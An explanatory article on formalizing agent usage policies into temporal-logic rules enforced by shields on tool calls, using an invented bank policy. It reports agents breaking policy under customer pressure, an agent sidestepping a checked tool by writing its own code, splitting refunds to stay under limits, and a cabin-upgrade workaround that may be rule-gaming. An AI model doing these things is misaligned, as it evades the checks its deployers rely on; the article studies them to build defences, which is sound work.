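# Translating natural-language usage policies into formal constraints on AI agent actions

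## From a written policy to a check on each action

Companies that use AI agents usually write the rules for them in ordinary prose. Such a document, called a usage policy, sets out what an agent may, must and must not do. Its author can be the developer of the AI model, the organisation that deploys it or a regulator. A program that blocks forbidden actions needs these rules translated from prose into a formal language, in which every expression has one fixed meaning and a computer can work out whether an action breaks a rule. People can do this translation by hand. When a program does it, today usually a language model, it is called autoformalization. Either way, the blocking program applies the formal rules exactly as written, including any mistakes.

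### How an agent acts, and where a check can sit

An AI agent here is a language model with access to tools, such as a payment system or a customer database. The model only outputs text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it never runs anything on its own. It emits a structured request, and other software carries the request out. This request, called a tool call, consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as `transfer(from: 17, to: 88, amount: 400)`. OpenAI's *Function calling* breaks the exchange into five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, the model returns a tool call, the application runs the matching code, the application sends back the result, and the model replies with a final answer or another call. A long task repeats this loop many times.

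A trace is the ordered record of a session. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) stores each step as the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the step's position. A full trace also includes the agent's messages, since an agent can break a rule just by what it writes to a customer. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as a function from the trace so far to a probability distribution over possible next calls. The same history can therefore lead to different calls on different runs, so nobody can know in advance exactly what the agent will do, as they could with a fixed script.

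A shield is a component outside the model that checks each proposed action before it is executed. It compares the action with a formal specification (the set of formulas or policy-language rules in force) and blocks any action that would violate it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a commercial version, a gateway that intercepts each tool request passing through it and evaluates the request before the tool runs. Some designs also take the history of calls into account. The test in *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, is typical of these designs. It allows a call only if the calls so far, together with the new one, form the beginning of a sequence that the policy allows.

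A shield can check only the actions that pass through it. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers and normally reports those calls to the application only after they have finished, so a shield inside the application is too late to block them. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a more serious problem, which is that an agent that can run code could write its own function for sending email and bypass the email tool that the shield checks.

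### Why not just put the policy in the prompt?

Pasting the policy into the model's instructions takes much less work, and it does help. But the instructions are another input to the model, so they can only shift the probabilities of its outputs. As Kaptein and colleagues point out, if the model outputs the forbidden call anyway, nothing in the prompt stops the application from running it. A shield runs as separate code after the model produces its output, so a persuasive customer may change what the model requests but not the formula the shield applies.

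*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. The system prompt stated that refunds must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a PayPal refund and threatened to complain, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the PayPal refund. Without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed to the tool-use policies 77.4% of the time and GPT-5 83.7% of the time. With the paper's shield enforcing the policies, both reached 100%. Newer models may well do better without enforcement, but even a low violation rate would produce many violations at a bank that handles a million calls.

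Even an obedient model can violate a policy if it lacks the facts that make an action forbidden. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), those facts were in company systems but not in the models' context, and the models broke policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. A shield can look up such facts. The one that Kamath and colleagues built compares the payment method in a proposed refund with the method on record for the order.

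Ordinary access control can also block an agent's actions, but it normally grants or denies a tool without regard to earlier events. A bank agent needs permission to make transfers, so such a control would not stop it from making one at the wrong time.

Blocking a bad call does not complete the customer's task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes tools that allow actions the policy forbids, so a violation leaves the database in a wrong state without producing an error message. Checking calls before execution raised gpt-4o-mini's success rate on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%, so most tasks still failed. Anand and colleagues include in each refusal the rule the agent was about to break and a suggested next call. With this method, the share of 51 banking tasks that Llama 3.1 completed in all five attempts rose from 0% to 76%, and the share for the stronger Qwen3.6 rose from 82% to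 90%.

Even some systems that block calls do not strictly enforce the policy. One setting that Elkoussy and Perez tested blocks a violating call with a warning, then allows it if the agent issues the same call again. This improved compliance in five of seven models, but it is closer to a firm prompt than to a shield because the agent can still make the call.

### The bank policy

The following invented policy for a customer-service agent at a bank will serve as the running example.

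- R1: Make no transfer from an account until you have verified the caller's identity for that account.
- R2: Refunds above $500 need a supervisor's approval of that charge.
- R3: No more than $5,000 may leave an account in a day.
- R4: Never disclose one customer's information to another person.
- R5: Offer no compensation unless the customer explicitly asks.
- R6: Always act in the customer's best interest.

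Real policies mix rules in a similar way. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* works through the example of a retail-bank agent with rules similar to R1, R2 and R6. Its versions of R1 and R2 are stricter, requiring the identity check within the previous 15 minutes and the supervisor's approval within the previous 30. R1 as written above sets no time limit, so a translator has to decide whether that was deliberate.

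### Translating R1 by hand

The translation starts with atomic propositions, basic statements that are true or false at each step of a trace. R1 uses two: transfer(a) is true at a step where the agent calls the transfer tool with account a as the source, and verified(a) is true at a step where an identity check for account a comes back successful.

Ordinary propositional logic can combine these with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", but it has no way to express order. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for that. For a trace of n steps, and for any statements p and q, they work as follows at step i:

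- G p ("always") is true if p is true at every step from i to n.
- F p ("eventually") is true if p is true at some step from i to n.
- O p ("once in the past") is true if p is true at some step from 1 to i.
- p U q ("until") is true if q is true at some step j, no earlier than i, and p is true at every step from i up to but not including j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 1. R1 becomes:

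G (transfer(a) → O verified(a))

Whenever there is a transfer from account a, a successful identity check for a must have occurred at that step or earlier. The formula is a template that must hold for each account separately. The table evaluates it on two four-step traces.

| Step | Compliant trace | Transfer rule for account 17 | Violating trace | Transfer rule for account 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
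| 1 | Identity check for 17 succeeds | true, no transfer | Identity check for 17 succeeds | true, no transfer |
| 2 | Agent reads balance of 17 | true, no transfer | Agent reads balance of 42 | true, no transfer |
| 3 | Agent transfers $400 from 17 | true, check at step 1 | Agent transfers $400 from 42 | **false**, no check for 42 |
| 4 | Agent confirms to caller | true, no transfer | Agent confirms to caller | true, no transfer |

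An "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, so the statement in brackets is true at every step without a transfer. In the compliant trace it is true at all four steps, so "always" holds. In the violating trace it is false at step 3, which is enough to make "always" false. The caller in that trace did pass an identity check, but for a different account.

When the agent proposes the transfer at step 3 of the violating trace, a shield adds the call to the two steps already recorded, evaluates the statement at the new step, finds it false and blocks the call before it runs. To enforce R1, the shield only has to store which accounts have passed a check.

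Formulas with "eventually" are harder to check on each action. Elkoussy and Perez give the example G (search → F cite), which means that every search must eventually be followed by a citation. An unfinished trace can't violate this rule, because the citation might still come, so they evaluate such rules after the run. Anand and colleagues instead treat ending the session as a call like any other and block it while a duty is unfulfilled, up to a preset limit on the number of calls.

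### The stages, and what can go missing at each

R1 is about as easy as policy rules get. For a whole document the work runs through six stages.

1. Sorting the rules. Someone has to decide which rules a check on actions can settle at all. R6 names no action, and once it drops out of the formal specification people may forget that it was ever in the policy.
2. Settling what the words mean. "In a day" in R3 could be a calendar day or the last 24 hours. If nobody at the bank chooses, the translator does, possibly without noticing.
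3. Choosing a formal language. Plain LTL cannot add up dollar amounts, so a translator confined to it might turn R3's cap on the daily total into a cap on each transfer. Among the languages in commercial use, Cedar looks only at the current request, while Dogwood can also look at the session's history.
4. Translating. A formula can lose a condition or an exception, or the link between two mentions of the same account.
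5. Connecting the formulas to real events. This is grounding, which means fixing how the truth of each atomic proposition depends on what actually happened. A bank that marks an account as verified when the agent requests the identity check, and not when the check succeeds, has a correct formula and no protection.
6. Testing the result. Tests that rest on the same misreading as the formula will agree with it. Anand and colleagues have one language model translate a manual while another writes labelled test traces from the same manual, and they are careful to call agreement between the two evidence and not proof.

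### Three questions about the result

"The agent complies with the policy" bundles together three claims that can fail independently.

Whether the shield enforces the formula is a software question, and the most tractable of the three. Every relevant action must pass through the shield, and the shield must evaluate the formula correctly and refuse when it should. The 100% conformance that Kamath and colleagues report is mostly an answer to this question, since a shield that refuses every call that breaks its specification conforms to that specification by design.

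Whether a rule's propositions match events can depend on how the system keeps records, as AWS's *Temporal policies* shows. AWS's service logs a permitted action that completes as a "response" and a denied one as an "error", and a condition written for one never matches the other. The service also keeps a separate history for each session, so a running total for R3 would restart at zero whenever the agent opened a new session and would miss transfers made earlier that day in other sessions. Where a tool returns free text, many systems have a language model decide which proposition the text makes true, which adds a fallible judgement to an otherwise deterministic check.

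The intended policy is the set of traces that the policy's authors would accept. A formula mistranslates the policy if it accepts a different set. The mistranslation is permissive if the formula accepts a trace that the authors would reject, and restrictive if it rejects a trace that they would accept. Writing R1 as G (transfer → O verified), with no mention of the account, is permissive because the formula accepts the violating trace in the table. Requiring the identity check at the step immediately before the transfer is restrictive because it rejects the compliant trace, which has a balance enquiry between the check and the transfer.

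A single formula can be both too strict and too loose. τ-bench has a rule close to R1, under which the agent must confirm the user's identity "by email or name+zip" before proceeding with any task. The formula Kamath and colleagues use to illustrate it covers only the tool that retrieves order details, and accepts confirmation only by email. Taken alone, it would block a customer who had confirmed by name and zip code, and would leave every other tool open to a customer who had confirmed nothing. Both errors would remain even if a shield enforced the formula flawlessly on perfectly recorded events. Automatic validation does not find them either. AWS compiles each translated rule to confirm that it parses and that the tools and fields it names exist, but tells its customers that the document's owner must judge whether the rule means what its author intended.

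## Sorting the rules that can be enforced from those that cannot

Sorting comes before translation because a human or machine translator that tries to formalise a rule the formal language cannot express may produce a valid formula that enforces a different rule. AWS gives this reason for filtering a policy document before its authoring service translates any of it.

### The procedure

The first step is to split compound sentences into single rules. One sentence in AWS's bank example allows refunds only during business hours and only up to $2,500. It contains two rules, and a shield might be able to enforce only one of them. The next step is to ask three questions about each rule.

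1. Does it concern an action that the shield can observe? A tool call qualifies, and so does a message if messages pass through the shield. An attitude or a motive does not.
2. Can a program decide whether its terms apply? AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* gives "when the amount is reasonable" as a condition that fails, and suggests a fixed limit of $10,000 instead.
3. Would permitting or denying a call satisfy it? Suppose the agent must redact a Social Security number before it stores a note. A shield that can only permit or deny could refuse to store the note, but it could not redact it.

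A rule that passes all three goes on to translation. A "no" is often provisional, since the bank may be able to reword the rule or start recording the missing fact.

### How much of a policy passes

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) first reviews the rules in 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents, drawn from papers posted between January 2022 and March 2026. Of these, 49 (61%) give the agent no safety requirement. In one, for example, the agent is expected to refuse to forge a passport but is never told to put safety ahead of the user's request. Another 19 (24%) state only vague goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining "unsafe". Seven state requirements that someone could verify, but two of these do so only for particular tasks. The other five have general rules, and all concern agents with a narrow job and a fixed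 set of tools.

The researchers then asked which requirements in three policies ordinary program code could enforce. The policies were for an airline's customer-service agent (from τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench), an in-car voice assistant (from CAR-bench), and an assistant that handles medical records (from MedAgentBench). Of the 226 candidate requirements, the researchers excluded 100 because they only gave information, concerned the wider system, or were impossible with the agent's tools.

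The researchers judged 93 of the remaining 126 rules (74%) enforceable: 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for the medical assistant. Simple mechanisms were enough for 88 of the 93, mostly checks on a call's arguments, but also fixed output formats, confirmation steps and message templates. The other five needed temporal logic or information-flow control, which tracks where data travels.

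A bank may still need temporal logic. One of the five was a rule to block all other tools until the user has authenticated, which is close to R1. The need for temporal logic also depends on where the facts are stored. R2 needs only a lookup if the bank's database records each supervisor's approval against the charge, but it needs a formula about the past if the approval appears only in the trace.

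The biggest weakness of the 74% figure is that language models wrote the medical policy. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 for verifiable rules, and it produced 50 requirements from a description of the assistant and its tools. An automated hazard analysis using GPT-5 added 38 more. Excluding that policy raises the enforceable share to 59 of 69, or 86%, and leaves no enforceable rules that need temporal logic or information flow. The other two policies come from benchmarks and may not resemble what companies write. The enforceable count also includes ten medical checks that the researchers expected to be possible but did not build, because they required expert knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

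### Violations and task success

In a third study, Hong and colleagues ran agents with and without the checks. The full policy was in the prompt both times.

| Benchmark and model | Tasks | Runs with a violation, no checks | Task success, no checks | Task success, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
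| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench with manipulative users, GPT-5 | 50 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

With the checks on, violations fell to zero. This was almost guaranteed, because the researchers counted only violations of enforceable requirements and used the same checks to detect violations as to block them. One of the checks could also miss violations. The modified cancellation tool confirms that a ticket belongs to the customer by comparing a user ID from the agent with the ticket owner's ID. On its own, this comparison would pass even if the agent supplied the owner's ID while talking to somebody else.

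The results on task success are more informative, because blocking calls could easily have made the agents less useful. Instead, task success rose, and the gains were statistically significant on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench but not on τ²-Bench. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent reads the error message and tries something permissible, which fits the gains Anand and colleagues got from explaining each refusal. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are old models by now, so their violation rates are weak evidence about current ones.

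### Two lists of rules that fail

Hong and colleagues found four kinds of rule among the 33 requirements that they could not enforce:

- Persona and style, such as a requirement that a medical assistant stay neutral.
- Bans on hallucination, such as a rule against giving information that came from neither the user nor a tool.
- Procedures, such as asking an airline customer for personal details before trip details.
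- Rules that need common sense, such as offering compensation only to a customer who "explicitly asks".

AWS's service also sets aside four kinds:

- Rules that are not about an action, such as acting in the customer's best financial interest.
- Rules that require the system to do something, such as the redaction rule above.
- Rules that AWS's policy language, Dogwood, cannot express, such as a ban on wire transfers at weekends and on federal holidays. Dogwood has no function for the day of the week and no holiday calendar.
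- Rules beyond the reach of its enforcement, such as a limit of ten transfers a day across all of a customer's sessions.

The lists are the same length, but they overlap less than that suggests. Most of the rules on Hong and colleagues' list can't be enforced because a program would have to understand a conversation to check them, and a richer formal language would not fix that. The weekend ban is unenforceable only in Dogwood. Any programmer could write a check for it, and a counter shared between sessions would handle the daily limit. A team whose software can't enforce a rule should therefore find out whether other software could.

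Conversely, AWS's service translates a rule against filing a dispute whose description contains a Social Security number. The resulting policy sends the text to a content check and compares the reported confidence with a threshold, 0.2 by default. Hong and colleagues use "enforceable" only for checks that work by deduction, so they would probably exclude this one if a model produced the confidence score. For procedural rules, a shield can enforce the order of two tool calls, but the order of two questions in a chat is much harder to check. Hong and colleagues suggest giving each stage of the conversation to a separate sub-agent, which would work but would require redesigning the system.

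### Sorting the bank policy

R1 and R2 pass all three questions. Each concerns a tool call and depends on a recorded fact (a successful identity check or an approval of a particular charge), and blocking the call is enough to satisfy the rule.

R3 can be enforced if the shield can read the bank's ledger, since the agent's trace doesn't include cash withdrawals or transfers made in other sessions. Even then, the shield can block only the agent's actions, so a customer could still exceed the cap by withdrawing $6,000 at a branch.

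R4 has to be split because the shield can enforce only part of it. When the agent emails a statement, the shield can compare the recipient with the account's owner. But the agent might also reveal another customer's affairs in a typed reply, in any wording, and comparing fields won't catch that. The bank could instead use information-flow control to keep other customers' data from reaching the agent.

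R5 fails on the second question because someone has to interpret what counts as an explicit request. For the same reason, Hong and colleagues classified as common sense an airline rule with almost identical wording. R6 fails on the first question because it does not specify an action.

### Sorting a laboratory's usage policy

The bank wrote its policy for one agent with known tools, whereas Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who uses the company's models, for any purpose. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the version that takes effect on November 12, 2026 mostly clarifies existing rules and also adds examples that reflect the longer, more independent work Claude now does. Anthropic's support page *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* illustrates how the policy applied to agents before this update.

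The table sorts eight clauses. Those on disclosure, human review, physical limits and responsibility come from the policy, and the others from the support page.

| Clause | Can a shield enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer-facing agents "must disclose to users that they are interacting with AI" | Not by blocking calls | The application can show a fixed notice at the start of each session |
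| A qualified person "must meaningfully review" high-risk recommendations | In part | A shield can demand a recorded approval from a named person, but cannot tell whether the review was meaningful |
| Limits on speed, force or dose must be enforced "independent of model output" | Yes | Each limit is a number, and the clause itself requires a check outside the model |
| Users are "responsible for ensuring that agents they build or deploy" comply | No | It assigns responsibility to people and concerns no particular action |
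| No agents that "bulk report people, users, or content" | Once someone picks a number | A shield can count reports, but "bulk" has no stated threshold |
| No access to another person's account with "stored credentials without authorization" | If the authorization is on record | The login is visible, but the account holder's consent may not be |
| No "multiple accounts to evade detection" | No | A shield can count new accounts, but the ban depends on their purpose |
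| No websites that "mimic legitimate webpages" | No | Resemblance is a judgement, and a test copy of a company's own site may be harmless |

Only the clause on physical limits can be enforced as written. Several of the others depend on consent or purpose, which a tool call does not reveal. For instance, the policy permits security research on a system if the system's owner has authorized it, so the same command can be allowed at one company and forbidden at another. The examples on the support page are also explicitly non-exhaustive, so an agent could pass a check for every one of them and still violate the policy.

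OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force from November 20, 2026, also requires someone to decide which actions it covers when it bans automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review".

The company deploying the agent is usually the one to translate the policy into rules, because it knows what the agent's tools do. Anthropic's policy requires human review of decisions such as closing a credit line. A bank whose agent had a tool for closing credit lines could require an approval record before each call. Companies can turn a general policy into enforceable rules this way, one deployment at a time, but mostly not the parts about purpose.

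### Replacing R5 with something enforceable

The bank can also change a rule until it passes. A stricter version of R5 would let the agent pay compensation only after the customer has submitted a request form:

G (compensate → O form)

Here "compensate" is true when the agent calls the compensation tool, and "form" is true when the customer submits the form. A program can check both. Submitting the form is an explicit request, so the new rule allows no payment that R5 would forbid. However, customers who ask plainly in the chat but never find the form won't be compensated.

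Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". They call this a weaker rule, but in one respect it is much stricter than R5, because it keeps the tool blocked even after an explicit request such as "please pay me back for the fee". Searching for the word anywhere in a message loosens the rule, but then "I don't want compensation, I want the error fixed" unlocks the tool. A rule that is purely looser than R5 has to accept every explicit request, however the customer words it. The simplest such rule allows compensation once the customer has sent any message, but this gives up nearly all of R5's protection.

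All of these rules govern only the tool, so the agent can still offer $50 in a message. Such promises can be expensive. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled. Whichever version the bank picks, it is knowingly mistranslating the policy, and the policy's owner should make that choice and record it.

### Where the remaining rules go

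AWS's service returns the rules it translated and a separate list of those it set aside. This is useful because it keeps a rule like R6 from being lost. The owner can try rewriting each set-aside rule, move it to another control or leave it to people.

Such a rule usually goes in the prompt. R6 belongs there, and AWS would also include it in the agent's training and evaluations. Hong and colleagues point out that removing the enforced rules from the prompt would shorten it, which might help the model follow the rest. It might also cause more blocked calls, since the agent would no longer know those rules in advance. They did not test this.

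A second language model can act as a judge for rules that depend on meaning. It could check each reply for another customer's details (R4) or decide whether a customer has asked for compensation (R5). This adds cost to every check, and the judge will sometimes be wrong, so it reduces the bank's risk of breaking a rule but doesn't guarantee compliance.

Human review suits rare decisions where a mistake would be serious. A shield can help by holding the call until an approval arrives, as it does for R2. R6 has no single call to hold, so a reviewer would have to read whole conversations, probably a sample of them after they end.

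## Settling what the words mean before translating them

A translator may not know how to formalize a rule even if a shield could enforce it. R3, for example, requires only addition, but someone must first decide when a day starts. Four defects cause this kind of uncertainty, and each needs its own remedy.

### Four defects in the bank policy

A phrase is ambiguous if it has two or more definite readings. For example, "in a day" in R3 can mean a calendar day or any 24-hour period. Suppose a customer asks the agent to transfer $3,000 at 11 p.m. on Monday and another $3,000 at 1 a.m. on Tuesday. The calendar reading permits both transfers, while the 24-hour reading blocks the second. Both readings are precise, so the translator can show the policy's owner the two outcomes and ask which one the bank wants. If nobody is available to ask, the 24-hour reading is the safer default because it blocks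 everything the calendar reading blocks (except on the 25-hour day when the clocks go back), though it may also block transfers that the bank meant to allow.

A word is vague when it has no sharp boundary. "Explicitly" in R5 is vague because requests range from blunt demands to hints, with no obvious point at which they stop being explicit. There is no short list of readings for the owner to choose from, so somebody has to draw a line, and any line will be partly arbitrary.

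An omission is a missing piece of the rule. R1 lacks a time limit, and R3 does not specify whose transactions count towards the cap, which could be the agent's alone or include direct debits and the customer's own withdrawals. The owner has to add these pieces, because a closer reading of the wording won't supply them. Omissions are easy to overlook because the formula looks finished without them.

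Open texture is harder to deal with. R4 forbids disclosing one customer's information to "another person". Suppose a customer's own AI assistant contacts the bank and asks for the customer's balance. The assistant might count as another person, or as a tool the customer is using, like a phone. If the people who wrote R4 never thought about AI assistants, the translator can't settle the question by finding out what they meant. The bank can decide this case today, but it can't list every such case in advance. It can only arrange for unfamiliar cases to reach someone with the authority to decide them, and choose what the shield does until that person decides.

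### Waismann's cat and Hart's park

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced open texture in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". He called it "Porosität der Begriffe" (porosity of concepts) in German, and William Kneale suggested the English name, according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023). *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) says that a predicate P has open texture if there could be an object a such that neither the established use of P nor the facts about the world determine whether P applies to a.

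Waismann imagined finding a cat in the next room that later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether it would be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. He argued that even "gold" is open, because a substance might pass every chemical test for gold and yet emit a new kind of radiation. He contrasted this openness with vagueness, which people can fix by "giving more accurate rules".

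Shapiro and Roberts observe that the failure of a background assumption can reveal open texture. They cite the philosopher Simon Blackburn's example of the word "mother", which was clear as long as the woman who produced the egg also carried the foetus and usually raised the child. R4 similarly assumes that whoever asks the bank a question is a person.

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. For example, if a fraudster imitates a customer's voice, the meaning of "the caller's identity" is clear and the bank only lacks evidence, so a better identity check would help. It would not help with the AI assistant, because the bank could know everything about the assistant and still have to decide whether to treat it as another person.

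The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a related point in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars is unclear. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Deduction can't resolve a case in the penumbra, because someone first has to decide whether the word applies. Similarly, a shield can deduce that it must block an unverified transfer only after something has classified the event as a transfer.

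Hart also described how a judge might avoid making that decision. The judge thinks of a standard vehicle, picks out three of its features and treats them as the definition in every context. A translator does much the same when defining an atomic proposition:

vehicle(x) ↔ used-on-land(x) ∧ carries-a-person(x) ∧ self-propelled(x)

Here ↔ means "exactly when" and ∧ means "and". According to Hart, this definition would ban an electric toy car and allow bicycles. The definition is precise, but nobody has asked whether it suits a park.

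### Fuller's reply

In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958), Lon Fuller argued against Hart that purpose matters even in cases that seem clear. People are sure the rule excludes a noisy car because a noisy car would defeat any purpose the rule is likely to have, whether quiet or safety. But suppose some local patriots want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any ordinary standard, yet it is far from obvious that the rule should exclude it.

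Fuller's other example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. Police arrest a passenger who fell asleep sitting upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Taken literally, the law covers only the passenger. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the man with the blanket and released the passenger would really be unfaithful to the law.

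The bank could run into the same problem with R1. Suppose it also has the agent pay customers' standing orders overnight. Each payment is a transfer in the core sense of the word, but there is no caller to verify, so the formula for R1 would block all of them, including rent payments. A judge could notice that something had gone wrong, but a shield would just apply the formula.

Fuller's point is more useful before translation than while the shield is running. If the owner writes down what each rule is for, the translator can look for cases in which the wording and the purpose give different results, and ask about them. The shield need not weigh purposes as it runs. Hart pointed out that sticking to a word's ordinary meaning can be a deliberate policy, for example because it is fairer to people accused of a crime. A bank might likewise want a transfer rule that no caller can argue with.

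### Would more definitions solve the problem?

A longer glossary would remove a lot of the uncertainty in the bank's policy, but not all of it. Shapiro and Roberts mention that people can agree to call a man "tall" if his height is at least 1.835 metres, and that a statute can replace the loose word "home" with the defined term "domicile". It is easier for a bank than for a legislature to define terms precisely, because the bank's agent acts through a limited set of tools with known arguments. For example, the bank could define "verified" to mean that the identity tool returned "success" for that account within the last 15 minutes.

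The usual objection to defining terms first is that it leads to a regress. Waismann argued that a definition can be no more precise than the words in it. If the bank defines an explicit request as "a statement in which the customer asks for money to make up for a loss", the translator then needs definitions of "asks" and "loss".

Defining terms by tool outputs stops the regress, since a program can read the output without interpreting it. But it does so in the same way as Hart's three features. If a customer's AI assistant supplies the right passcode, the tool returns "success" and the formula permits the transfer. The definition still leaves open whether the bank has "verified the caller's identity" in the sense R1's authors intended.

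So the claim is partly right. Good definitions handle the ordinary calls, probably the great majority, and make the bank's choices visible, but they can't guarantee that the policy will settle every future case.

### Where "explicitly asks" stops deciding

R5 allows the agent to offer compensation only if the customer "explicitly asks". Suppose the bank missed a rent payment and the customer's landlord charged a $35 late fee. The table shows five things the customer might tell the agent.

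| Customer's words | Do they ask for something? | Do they specify money? | Is it an explicit request for compensation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd like $50 in compensation for the missed payment." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Can you do something about the late fee this caused?" | Yes | No, a letter to the landlord might be enough | Unsettled |
| "Do customers get anything when this happens?" | Only for information, if taken literally | No, but money is the likely meaning | Unsettled |
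| "This cost me $35 and I shouldn't be out of pocket." | No | Yes | Probably not, although the wish is obvious |
| "My last bank looked after me when things went wrong." | No | No | No |

The wording of R5 settles the plain request and the hint, but not the second utterance or the complaint about being out of pocket. In the second utterance, the customer is certainly asking but has not specified compensation. In the complaint, the customer is explicit about the money but never asks for it.

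Knowing the rule's purpose would help here. If R5 exists to save money, the bank may want to accept only the plain request. If it exists to stop the agent from placating annoyed customers with cash they never wanted, the bank could also accept the complaint about the $35. The agent could ask "Would you like compensation?", but that comes very close to the unprompted offer that R5 forbids.

Once the owner has ruled on each of the five utterances, the bank should keep the utterances with their verdicts. These examples may help a translator more than another definition would, and the bank can reuse them to test any check it builds.

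### A forbidden flight change that became allowed

Two clear rules can also combine in a way that nobody planned. Anthropic's November 2025 announcement of its model Claude Opus 4.5 gives an example from τ²-Bench, in which an airline customer wanted to change the flights on a basic economy booking. The airline's policy forbids this, but it lets any customer change cabins, even on a basic economy booking. The model's solution was to upgrade the cabin first and then change the flights, which the new fare allowed. The benchmark scored this as a failure because the expected response was a refusal.

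There is a good case for calling it compliance, since the policy expressly permits each step. The customer has to pay any difference in fare, so the airline is selling flexibility at a price it sets. Anthropic called the solution legitimate, and a human agent who suggested it might well earn praise for good service.

One reason to call it evasion is that the benchmark's expected answer is a refusal, which suggests that the policy was meant to require one. The wording also gives this view some support, since the policy allows basic economy customers to change cabin "without changing the flights", which could mean that only customers who keep their flights may upgrade. And if the agent moved the booking back to basic economy afterwards, the customer would end up with exactly what the policy forbids. Anthropic acknowledged that finding clever ways around intended constraints could, in other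 contexts, count as gaming the rules.

A translator has to choose what the policy's words mean. Let change(r) be true when the agent changes the flights on booking r, and let basic(r) be true at a step if r is in basic economy when the agent makes its call. The symbol ¬ means "not".

- G (change(r) → ¬basic(r)) forbids flight changes on bookings that are currently in basic economy.
- G (change(r) → ¬O basic(r)) forbids them on bookings that have been in basic economy at any earlier step of the trace as well.

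The model's solution satisfies the formula about the current cabin but violates the stricter one about the past. But if the shield has access to the booking's whole history, the stricter formula will also stop a customer who upgraded for the legroom from changing flights a week later, when they need a different one.

The wording alone seems to favor compliance slightly. But Anthropic described the solution as unanticipated. If so, the benchmark's authors had probably never formed a view about this trace, and the intended policy has a gap until they do. The bank policy has a similar gap in R2, because an agent could refund a $600 charge in two $300 payments, each below the $500 limit.

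### Finding ambiguity by translating a sentence several times

A translator who has settled on one reading may not notice another. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, use the randomness of language models to find readings that would not show up in a single translation. Their system, VERIMED, has Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate the same sentence five times independently. It then uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true and can often prove that none exist.

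For each pair of translations A and B, the solver looks for a situation that satisfies A but not B, and then for one that satisfies B but not A:

C ∧ A ∧ ¬B  and  C ∧ B ∧ ¬A

C stands for background facts, such as the fact that flow rates are never negative. If neither search succeeds, A and B are equivalent. If either succeeds, the solver returns the situation it found, called a witness. For two translations of R3, a witness could be the pair of $3,000 transfers on either side of midnight. VERIMED has a language model rewrite the sentence using the witnesses, and repeats the process until all five translations are equivalent. A person reviews the final wording.

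Hall and Eiers tested this on 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters a patient's blood. VERIMED flagged 12 of them (19%) at first and none after rewriting. One pair of requirements set a limit on air in the blood for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and a different limit for "200 to 400 mL/min". The translations differed in how they treated a flow of exactly 200, a detail that a human reader easily misses. The bank would need an extended version for rules such as R1, because VERIMED describes the machine's current state and only approximates requirements about order and time.

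Disagreement doesn't always mean the sentence was ambiguous. In one flagged requirement, the rewrite did little more than replace "put the machine in bypass" with "activate bypass mode". The disagreement was probably about which variable to use rather than what the sentence meant.

Agreement is even weaker evidence of clarity, because five translations by the same model can all rest on the same unstated assumption. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an aerospace requirement that the output "will be set" to one of four values in a certain mode. The intended meaning was that this would happen eventually, but GPT-4o wrote a formula that required it immediately. An existing translation tool, nl2spec, gave a consistent result, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error.

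The variables can also hide a difference in meaning. Hall and Eiers give the model a fixed list of 85, and when they altered each of the 64 requirements, VERIMED missed one change because those variables could not express it. If the bank's list has a variable for "verified" but none for the time of the check, every translation of R1 will agree and none will reveal the missing time limit. Repeated translation also won't bring up the question of AI assistants if the list treats everyone who contacts the bank as a person.

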